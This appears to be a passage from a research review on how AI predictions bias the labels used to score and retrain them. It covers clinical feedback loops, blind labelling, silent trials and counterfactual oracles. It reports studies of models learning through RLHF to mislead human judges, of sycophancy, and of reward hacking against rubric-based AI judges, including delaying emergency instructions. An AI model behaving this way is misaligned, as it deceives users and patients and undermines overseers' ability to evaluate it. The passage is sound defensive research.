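They also bounded how dishonest the best report can be. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, their bound implies that the gap between the best report and the label probability it produces is at most λ times the report's distance from 50%. In the example with λ = 0.2, the report is 0.633 and the label probability is 0.607. The gap of 0.027 is exactly the maximum the bound allows. In their simulations with the same kind of score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

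In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. The 10% forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes a run about 95% likely, but its expected loss is only 0.054, the lowest available, so the scoring rule favours the forecast most likely to ruin the bank.

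For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, one can design scoring rules under which the best-scoring report is as close to honest as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, such as a choice between pneumonia, heart failure and neither. Chan (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed rules that avoid it in a model that includes audits.

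### Retraining on stored labels

The analysis so far covers the report that would score best if the forecaster took its own influence into account, but most medical prediction models aren't trained that way. A team collects last year's films and labels and fits a new model to them. The labels already exist, so the new model's outputs can't change them, and the best fit is r, the rate at which doctors wrote "pneumonia" while the old model's output was on the screen.

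If the old model predicted p, its replacement will predict (1 − λ)q + λp, which multiplies the error by λ. For example, if the first version predicts 0.9 when the truth is 0.6, and λ is 0.5, later versions will predict 0.75, 0.675 and 0.638. The third premise fails here, because training fits the model to the doctors' deference as if it were a fact about the patients and doesn't reward the model for causing it. Old errors can still take a long time to fade. With λ = 0.9, the prediction is still about 0.70 after ten rounds. The error persists indefinitely only if λ = 1.

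Retraining can remove the model's own mistakes from the labels, but not the mistakes people would have made without seeing its predictions. If unaided doctors would write "pneumonia" in 70% of cases when the true rate is 60%, the model converges to 70%.

This reassuring result depends on doctors seeing the probability itself. Suppose they see only a flag, which appears when the model's estimate is above 50%, and they treat it like a prediction of 100%. If the model mistakenly flags patients who have a 30% chance of pneumonia, and doctors give the flag half the weight (λ = 0.5), they will label 65% of those patients positive. The next model learns the 65% rate and flags the same patients again, so the error becomes permanent. Any λ above about 0.29 would have the same effect.

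Simulations show how this can get worse from one update to the next. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used models that predicted death and the records of 31,269 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. When the simulated doctor trusted a false alarm, the simulation recorded the predicted death as the outcome before the next update, as in the team's 2022 work.

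The researchers initially set the false-positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death, at 20%. After each update they chose a new threshold to keep the rate at 20% on the accumulated data. But many false alarms in that data were now labeled as correct, so the real rate on untouched test records kept rising. With logistic regression, a simple model, the AUROC hardly moved, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking stayed much the same. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the rise in false positives.

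The false-positive rate also depended on how the team updated the model. It rose fastest when each update used only the newest records, and slowest when it used all the data, including records from before the model was introduced. In one comparison, updating the model every year worked better than leaving it unchanged if its predictions had no influence, but worse if they did.

The false-positive rate also rose more slowly when doctors followed only some of the predictions. In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its false-positive rate increased, which slowed the rise for one type of model but not for another. That version may overstate the benefit, because the doctors adjusted their trust using the error rate on the original, unaltered labels. In a real hospital, the error rate available to them might be calculated from the altered labels.

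In the 2022 simulations, Adam and colleagues found that correcting a random half of the false alarms protected the model more than halving their number with a stricter threshold. Random corrections catch some of the errors the model is most confident about, while a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones. When the initial false-positive rate was 20%, complex neural networks got worse faster than logistic regression because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

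The wrong labels were hard to find afterwards. Methods that look for mislabelled records did worse on these errors than on random ones, and on a credit risk dataset none of them beat chance. On the hospital data, the best remedy in both sets of simulations was a crude one, leaving out of each update every patient the model had predicted would die. Colacci and colleagues, who studied retraining after a real deployment in Toronto, also suggest that removing outcomes the model may have affected could help. A silent trial, in which a model runs with its predictions hidden, can't reveal the problem in advance because nobody acts on the predictions.

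These simulations show what would happen if doctors trusted a model to a given degree, but they don't measure how much doctors actually trust one. They also assume that predictions can turn survivors into deaths but never the reverse. The model's errors spread even though nothing in the process rewards it for finding outputs that doctors will believe, so a hospital could end up with a badly distorted model without any persuasion.

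When a prediction changes the outcome that is later recorded, plain retraining can have the opposite effect. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* considers what happens when a new risk score replaces one that doctors already act on. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of serious illness, and doctors treat them because of their old score, which lowers the risk to 10%. A model fitted to those records will predict a 10% risk. If the hospital then replaces the old score with the new one, doctors may stop treating the group, and 40% will fall ill.

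### Choosing between models in live use

The third premise becomes true when someone compares outputs by the labels that each one produced. Suppose a hospital tries out two versions of the X-ray model on similar patients, one that honestly reports 0.6 for the faint shadows and one that reports 1.0. With λ = 0.5, the expected Brier losses are as follows, along with those for a report of 0.8:

| | Labels made with 0.6 on screen | Labels made with 1.0 on screen |
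|---|---|---|
| Report of 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Report of 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Report of 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A team that works from stored labels compares figures within a single column. If the honest model was on the screen, the honest report does best. If the overconfident model was on the screen, a report of 0.8 does best, which would move that model part of the way back towards the truth.

The live trial instead compares the 0.24 at the top left with the 0.20 at the bottom right, because it scores each version on labels which that version influenced. As a result, the hospital keeps the overconfident model. Both versions could have come from ordinary training on old records, since the hospital rewarded influence when it chose between them. If the hospital repeats this every year with a few new candidates, its models may get steadily better at getting people to agree with them.

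Reinforcement learning automates this kind of choice. The system tries different outputs, receives a score for each, and changes the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. In the influence-weight model, a small increase in the report changes the expected loss at the rate

2(p − r) + λ(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − r) is how the loss changes with the report if the labels stay fixed, and λ(1 − 2p) is the further change that comes from the report's influence on the labels. These correspond to learning and steering in performative prediction. Plain retraining responds only to the first term, while reinforcement learning responds to the sum. At an honest report of 0.6 with λ = 0.5, the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so raising the report slightly lowers the loss.

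Fresh labels from live reviewers therefore don't by themselves create an incentive to persuade those reviewers. Training can update a model after every label a doctor confirms and still treat each label as unaffected by the model's prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated updates of this kind lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point, as plain retraining does.

The argument that numerical predictors learn to exaggerate rests on theory and simulation. There may be no published experiment in which a model that outputs only probabilities learned to overstate them by training on labels from live reviewers. Such a model also has few ways to persuade anyone, since it can only raise or lower a number.

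### Training on human approval

A written answer gives a model many more ways to win approval. It can be longer or more confident, cite a statistic that doesn't exist, or agree with the reader. A text model therefore satisfies the fourth premise much more easily.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements. People compare or rate answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The ratings are confirmed labels because the raters read the answers before judging them. The developers may have collected the ratings months earlier, but they use the reward model to score answers throughout training, so it works like a live reviewer with the same weaknesses as the raters.

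*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on these preferences sometimes led models to agree with users instead of answering truthfully. This resembles the numerical example in which the best-scoring report confirmed the doctors' mistake.

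Selection can have this effect without any change to the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N answers to a question and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong but so convincing that the reward model scores them above all others. A user who gets a single random answer will see one of these 5% of the time, while a user who gets the best of 16 will see one 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

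Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The first model had to choose between two answers to each question and argue for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one based on general chatbot preferences and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

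The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and ten students to judge the programs, with time limits of three and ten minutes. They paid more for correct judgements. In the table, the right-hand column gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved before and after training, on questions that the model got wrong both times:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved |
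|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. For stories with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which calls the result a "performance illusion". Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model's wrong programs could still pass every test a judge wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one, even though the trained model had a lower pass rate on the dataset's own tests (26.8% compared with 58.3%).

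As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong.

### What the re-examination found

The results for stories now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that during training the model was given only the first part of each story, fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) out of an average of about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, this text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story.

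So the model usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it. Training could only improve how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers and argued for it whatever the question.

A later run of the experiment used full stories for both models and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, so under these conditions being right was a good way to earn approval.

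It is less clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task. But the test also suggests that the older model or the lack of a reasoning step contributed to accuracy falling as the reward rose, which Chandna and colleagues attribute entirely to the missing text.

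Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three experiments, and they didn't repeat the human judgements. The reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments wasn't given the stories either, so the same objection applies to it. The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of their article on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

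That version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that shortening long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since many real reviewers judge answers without reading the source. But the 2024 paper presented its method as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward models lacked the stories.

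Together, the two sets of results suggest that the incentive depends heavily on whether the reviewer can check the answer. In the influence-weight model, λ is close to 1 for a reviewer who can't see the story, because they have only the argument to go on. A reviewer with the full story can often tell when the argument is false, so λ is much smaller and accuracy is a better way to get approval.

The source of the feedback also matters. Chandna and colleagues distinguish annotators, whom a company can pay and instruct to check answers, from users, who may just reward what they like. They accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

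### AI judges of clinical text

By late 2026, the reviewer was often another AI system. Companies use language models to draft notes from doctors' conversations with patients, and one company's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Doctors can't check that much text, so developers use AI judges, which are models that grade the output against criteria written by clinicians. In a November 2026 perspective, Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that once a team uses the judge's scores to train a model or choose a prompt, the judge becomes part of the intervention it was supposed to measure.

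For example, a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns can pass if the rubric doesn't mention follow-up instructions. A team that keeps whichever version scores highest may then make such omissions more common. Adding the missing criterion may not be enough, because across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, although they were good at spotting additions and changes.

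*Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning*, a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, compared a model before and after training on rubrics. Judges with a medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric rated them lower than the original's for factual correctness. The model had learned to give answers that did better under the rubric than in a more general reading.

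In *Scoring higher, answering worse*, the reward for a medical consultation added up points for separate items, so a model could delay the most important instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. The trained model's answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on doctors' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

Changing only the prompt can have similar effects. In a study by Afrasyab, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from a different family of models. The same prompt lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model that used it. A team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in correct diagnoses.

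These studies support the third and fourth premises for written medical answers, but the models learned to satisfy an AI judge. A doctor might have noticed the delayed instruction at once. Neither of the two training studies measured harm to patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective study that trained models on an AI judge's labels and on clinicians' labels, then compared the results using clinical measures independent of the judge. It is therefore unknown how much of the problem would remain if clinicians gave the scores.

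Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same distinction between stored and live labels that applies to the X-ray model. If developers consult a judge throughout training, the model gets repeated chances to exploit the judge's errors. A model trained on a fixed set of the judge's labels can still learn the errors in that set, but it can't search for new ones. People can also audit the fixed set.

### Reward without intent

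A process can reward persuasion even if the model doesn't intend to persuade anyone. In the hospital's live trial, the overconfident version won because doctors agreed with it more often, although it had no information about them and no way to plan around them. Evolution can similarly give an insect the colours of a wasp without the insect knowing anything about birds.

To intend to persuade the reviewer, a model would need some internal representation of what the reviewer believes, and would need to select its output because of its effect on that belief. Oesterheld and colleagues assume something like this, since the forecaster in their theory knows how its report will change the outcome. But trial and error could lead a much simpler system to the same report.

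In Wen and colleagues' term "unintended sophistry", "unintended" means that the developers didn't intend it, whether or not the model did. A probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work. When Wen and colleagues used a similar probe on the model they had trained by RLHF, it did little better than guessing. There may have been no deception to detect, or it may have taken a form that the probe couldn't recognise.

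*Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that when a model can earn reward without being right, training makes it indifferent to the truth, a state between honest error and deliberate deceit. The results include empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). This description fits the model that defended the same answer letter whatever the question, because its arguments had no connection to the story and so it had no true answer to hide.

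A team that looks for signs of deceptive intent could clear a model that has learned only which phrases win approval, although that model misleads reviewers as often as one that intends to deceive them. Comparing approved answers with independently established ones would reveal both models' errors.

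## Blind labelling, independent adjudication and withheld predictions

To find out whether a model's predictions are correct or labellers just tend to agree with them, a team needs labels that would have been the same without the predictions. The four main ways to get such labels differ in cost and in how much of the model's influence they remove.

### Recording an answer before seeing the prediction

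In the cheapest design, the doctor reads the film, records a diagnosis, looks at the model's flag and then records a second diagnosis. The software stores both diagnoses and locks the first. The hospital can base treatment on the second diagnosis and score the model against the first.

This closes the judgement path for the first answer. If nobody else has acted on the flag yet, it also closes the other two paths, but the doctor then has very little evidence for the first answer. A CT scan that the doctor orders after seeing the flag can improve only the second answer.

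The design also relies on doctors making a proper effort the first time. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, warns that readers may report too little on the unaided reading, which makes the software look more helpful than it is. The agency suggests choosing some cases at random to end after the unaided reading, and telling readers which ones only when they have finished it, so that they can't count on a second chance.

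The guidance also describes a crossover design, in which readers see half the cases with the software and half without, then swap after a break long enough to forget the images. This cancels the effect of always doing the same kind of reading second, which was a weakness of the experiment with English breast screening readers. But the results vary more, because people don't always read an image the same way twice.

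It also matters who compares the two answers. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery before consulting a chatbot, so those decisions were blind. But the same staff then judged whether the chatbot's advice matched their own decisions, and that judgement is a confirmed label. Someone who had decided to postpone an operation might generously count "consider postponing" as a match.

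Randomly assigning doctors to record a diagnosis before or after seeing a model's prediction could measure the benefit of answering first, but there may be no published trial that does this. In the closest study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians reviewed each patient's case before any prediction appeared. They then saw no predictions, all of them, or a selection from which the researchers had removed some potentially harmful ones. Removing these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, so reviewing the case first had not fully protected the clinicians from that bias.

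The selection also led to more false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A team that hides predictions to get blind labels should therefore choose the cases at random, so that a missing prediction carries no information about the case.

### Blind readers and a blind adjudicator

A more reliable label comes from two people who see neither the prediction nor each other's answer. If they disagree, a third person decides between the answers without knowing who gave which. If the team also wants this adjudicator to consider the model's answer, that answer should appear unmarked among the others, as it did for the judges in the parser experiment.

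Even when the model's answer is unmarked, it can influence the label by adding an option that neither reader had thought of. This can't happen when the readers have split on a yes-or-no question, because they have already given both possible answers. For open-ended tasks, leaving the model's answer out is safer.

A second reviewer adds much less if both have seen the same suggestion. Suppose half of a model's mistakes are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while each reviewer catches only a tenth of the rest. One reviewer then catches 55% of the mistakes. A second raises this only to 59.5%, because both tend to miss the same subtle ones. If they missed mistakes independently, the two would catch about 80%. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements will never see the 40.5% of mistakes that both reviewers accepted.

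FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example of how badly this can distort a score. Researchers compare a new test with an older method in 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test finds 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The two methods agree on 211 patients but are both wrong about seven of them.

Now suppose a perfect referee rechecks only the nine disagreements, and the researchers correct the older method's labels to match. The new test then appears to find 45 of 46 cases, a sensitivity of 97.8%. Six patients whom both methods missed count as healthy, and one shared false alarm counts as a real case. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving disagreements alone, even with a perfect referee, and says researchers must also recheck at least some of the agreements. Abou Mrad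 and colleagues give the same advice about AI judges, and add that the people rechecking the cases should not know the judge's verdict.

FDA's 2022 guidance also recommends that the clinicians who decide the right answers in a device study, the truth-setters, should not be the study's readers. It says the company should report how many truth-setters there were, their qualifications, what they knew about each patient and how it combined their opinions. Separating the two groups keeps readers from being scored against their own answers, but would not by itself stop the truth-setters from seeing the software's marks.

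The 2007 guidance defines a reference standard as one established without considering the new test's result. It recommends that an expert panel create its standard independently of those results, ideally before the study collects any specimens.

In draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI, FDA asks companies to describe how they blinded the clinicians who determined the ground truth. It also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions. Two annotators who started from the same pre-annotation could satisfy this recommendation, although a full account of the blinding should reveal what they had seen. The final version is on the "B-list" of an FDA agenda for planned guidance. None of these documents is binding.

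### A random blind sample

In the study of Czech grammar, blind labelling took almost 1.7 times as long as assisted labelling. A team can avoid most of the extra time by letting annotators see the model's suggestions for most items and labelling a random sample blind as well. At that rate, relabelling 500 of 10,000 items blind would add about 8.5% to the work.

Suppose the model matches the blind labels on 77% of the 500 items, as it would in the earlier example of a model that is right 80% of the time. The standard error is

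√(0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 73% to 81%. The same model scored 88.4% on confirmed labels, so the audit would easily detect the difference. It could miss a difference of two or three points, and halving the standard error would take 2,000 blind labels.

The sample has to include items that reviewers accepted unchanged, because these contain the model's uncorrected mistakes. It also has to include items on which the model was confident, because models make mistakes on those too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* how to use a model's confidence safely. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. (Harine Choi, who led this work, is not the Choi of the experiment with policy experts.)

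They tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, where the true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 points when the number of checks in each group was proportional to its size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence reduced the error slightly with proportional allocation and increased it with equal allocation.

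### What a blind reader can still see

Suppose a hospital asks two doctors to decide from the records which patients had sepsis, without showing them the model's alerts. The doctors still see the blood cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics that followed an alert. Staff may order more tests when they can see an alert, as they did in the Saudi trial, so the two doctors would have more evidence about some patients than about others. They might also take a burst of tests in the middle of the night as a sign that a colleague had suspected sepsis.

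The hospital could cut off each record at the moment of the alert, but the doctors would lose later results that might settle the diagnosis. A better solution is to give every patient in a random sample the same tests, whether or not the model flagged them. This closes the evidence path for those patients but leaves the event path open. If early antibiotics prevented organ failure in a patient, the record contains no organ failure for a reader to find.

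Only withholding the prediction until the label is fixed closes all three paths:

| Design | Judgement path | Evidence path | Event path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the prediction | Closed for the first answer | Closed for the first answer, if nobody has acted on the prediction | Closed for the first answer, if nobody has acted on the prediction |
| Blind readers and adjudicator, using the finished record | Closed | Open | Open |
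| Random blind sample of assisted work | Closed for the sample | Open, unless everyone in the sample gets the same tests | Open |
| Prediction withheld until the label is fixed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients but withholds its predictions from the staff treating them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys were obstructed. The label was whether the child eventually needed surgery to relieve an obstruction.

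A surgeon who saw the prediction might have been more willing to operate, and the operation would then have made the prediction count as correct. To prevent this, a separate research team recorded the predictions from August to December 2020 while the clinicians worked as usual, and later collected the decisions about surgery.

The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset, but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. The model flagged every kidney in the trial as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but the main cause of the drop was the image files. The original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

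The researchers had tried several other fixes on the same data, so a second silent trial was a fairer test. After retraining, the model's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92 on 711 new kidneys. If surgeons had seen and trusted the broken version, they could have performed some unnecessary operations that made its wrong predictions look correct, hiding part of the failure.

A silent trial also suits outcomes that staff can change. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested the model by storing its predictions for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 without showing them to clinicians. If staff had seen a prediction of a short stay, they might have arranged an earlier discharge and helped make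 the prediction come true.

A published study described as "silent" may still have shown staff some predictions, so the description needs checking. The researchers in Singapore called their test a silent deployment, although staff read the chatbot's answers after making their decisions. A trial can also be silent for one model while staff see another's alerts. The hospitals testing Epic's new sepsis model, for example, hid only the old model's alerts. Hidden alerts can also leak, as some did in the Saudi trial.

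Withholding a useful prediction may harm patients. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent deployment complicates informed consent and equipoise, the requirement that researchers be unsure which group of patients will do better. This objection is weak while nobody knows whether a model works, as the kidney model shows, but much stronger once there is evidence of a benefit, such as the reduction in deaths that the Saudi trial found after adjustment. A hospital could then hide predictions for a small random sample of the patients for whom a missed warning would do little harm, but the measured accuracy would apply only to patients like them.

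### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a similar arrangement for training oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. They were concerned that a very capable oracle might choose its answers for their effect on readers.

Their counterfactual oracle answers every question, but in a small random share of cases, called erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and people read the answer. The reward is

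R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design as two modes that each remove a different causal link. One mode lets people read the answer but stops it from affecting the reward, and the other lets it affect the reward but shows it to nobody, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading anyone. In the terms used for training on confirmed labels, the design removes the third premise, that training gives a model credit for the changes its output causes.

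Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when they were public. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

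An investor would want the 10.5, but someone trying to prevent a danger wants to know what would happen if nobody were warned, which the counterfactual oracle is designed to predict.

The design has practical limits. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in 100 is hidden, the other 99 provide no feedback. Someone must also be able to establish the outcome when the answer is hidden. If the question is whether a treatment will work, for instance, doctors must give the treatment in those cases.

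People also cannot put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting what happens after they read the second one's answer. A hospital makes the same mistake if it hides one model's flag but shows doctors a similar model's flag. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's internal planning. People can then read every real answer, but the quality of the answers presumably depends on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads them.

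### Estimating the influence weight

A blind audit can show that predictions influence labels. To estimate λ, the share of a label's probability that comes from the displayed prediction, a team has to randomise which prediction people see, or whether they see one.

Suppose researchers collect films with the same kind of faint shadow. They show doctors a probability of 90% for a random half of the films and 50% for the rest. If the doctors write "pneumonia" for 74% of the first group and 62% of the second, then

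λ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.30.

With 500 films in each group, the standard error is about 0.07, so even a fairly large experiment gives only a rough estimate. Researchers would have to use old films, since they couldn't show doctors false probabilities about patients who are waiting for treatment.

Randomly hiding the real prediction is easier to justify, and a random blind sample already does this. If doctors diagnose pneumonia in 60% of similar cases when the prediction is hidden, and in 75% when they see a prediction of 90%, then λ is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.50. This method fails when the prediction is close to what doctors would have written without it. If they saw a prediction of 60%, the rate would stay at 60% whether they ignored it or copied it, so the team needs cases where the model and unaided doctors differ.

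Comparing doctors who choose to open the AI panel with those who don't is no substitute, because doctors may open it mainly for difficult films.

### Correcting scores with a few blind labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap labels with a small random sample of trusted ones. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a version that gives each item the value

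g + (S / π)(Y − g).

Here g is the easily obtained measurement, Y is the trusted one, S is 1 if the item is in the trusted sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the item's chance of being in that sample. Averaged over all items, the formula gives the average of g plus the average error found in the sample.

To estimate a model's accuracy, let g indicate whether its answer matches the assisted label, and let Y indicate whether it matches the blind one. Suppose the model matches the assisted labels on 88.4% of 10,000 items. On the 500 items that the team also labels blind, it matches 88% of the assisted labels and 77% of the blind ones. The difference is 11 points, so the corrected estimate is 88.4 − 11 = 77.4%.

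The assisted labels add little precision here because they miss half of the model's mistakes and so give little information about where those mistakes are. With the error rates from the earlier example, they reduce the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.7, about the same as increasing the number of blind labels from 500 to 600.

Wang and Li also found that AI labels don't always help when combined with a few human ones to estimate how categories of text vary between sources. On a set of online comments with 300 human labels, the simple correction was less accurate than the human labels alone for two of the three AI models. A version that first learned from the human sample how to use the models' probabilities did better than human labels alone in all nine comparisons.

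The human labels define what the team is estimating in this method. If the people who labelled the 500 "blind" items had seen the model's answers, the correction would bring the result back to about 88%, and more such labels would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

Blind labellers make mistakes too, and Choi and colleagues give a formula for adjusting the score. Let r be the share of the model's answers that checkers mark as right, s the chance that they accept a right answer, and α the chance that they accept a wrong one. The true accuracy θ is then

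θ = (r − α) / (s − α).

If blind labellers get 5% of the answers wrong on a yes-or-no task, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, then s is 0.95 and α is 0.05. An agreement rate of 77% gives (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 80%, the model's true accuracy. The adjustment also divides the standard error by s − α, which raises it from 1.9 points to 2.1. Any uncertainty about s and α adds to that error, and a larger audit doesn't remove this added uncertainty.

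The error rates in the formula must come from people working under the same conditions as those who produced the score. The reviewer who produced the 88.4% score accepted 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The formula gives 80% with those rates, but almost 93% with the blind labellers' rates. The checkers in Choi and colleagues' set-up can see the answers they judge, so rates from blind work could be badly wrong there.

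When a team uses imperfect human labels to measure an AI judge's reliability, the correction also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. This assumption fails if the labellers saw the judge's verdict.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 70% of all answers, and the formula correctly gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%. If the human checkers copy the judge's verdicts, the judge appears to make no mistakes, so s is 1, α is 0, and the formula gives 70%.

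Even with perfect human labels, AI judges rarely reduced the amount of human labelling needed. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on each of two benchmarks. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking the model directly in six pairings on the text benchmark and in none on the benchmark with images.

### Payment and planted errors

Most labels in a large project will still come from annotators who see the model's suggestions, so the team has to keep these annotators checking the suggestions. This gets harder as models improve. Suppose a proper check takes effort that an annotator values at five cents and catches any mistake, and the company pays a fixed amount for each correct label. Checking is then worthwhile for the annotator only if the payment is at least $1 when the model is wrong 5% of the time, or at least $5 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

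Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem. For simple rules like the one above, the payment needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the model's error rate. More elaborate rules can slow this growth but not stop it.

Their solution is to plant wrong suggestions in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for correcting them. If a company plants errors in 10% of tasks and pays 60 cents for each one caught, checking a task earns six cents on average, which is more than it costs. This holds no matter how rarely the model itself makes mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the model's answers or reusing its past mistakes, which are harder to recognise as plants.

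The evidence for the scheme comes only from theory and simulations that assume annotators respond perfectly to incentives, which real annotators may not do. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, although it depended on finishing in the top 10% and so was a less direct reward than the scheme's.

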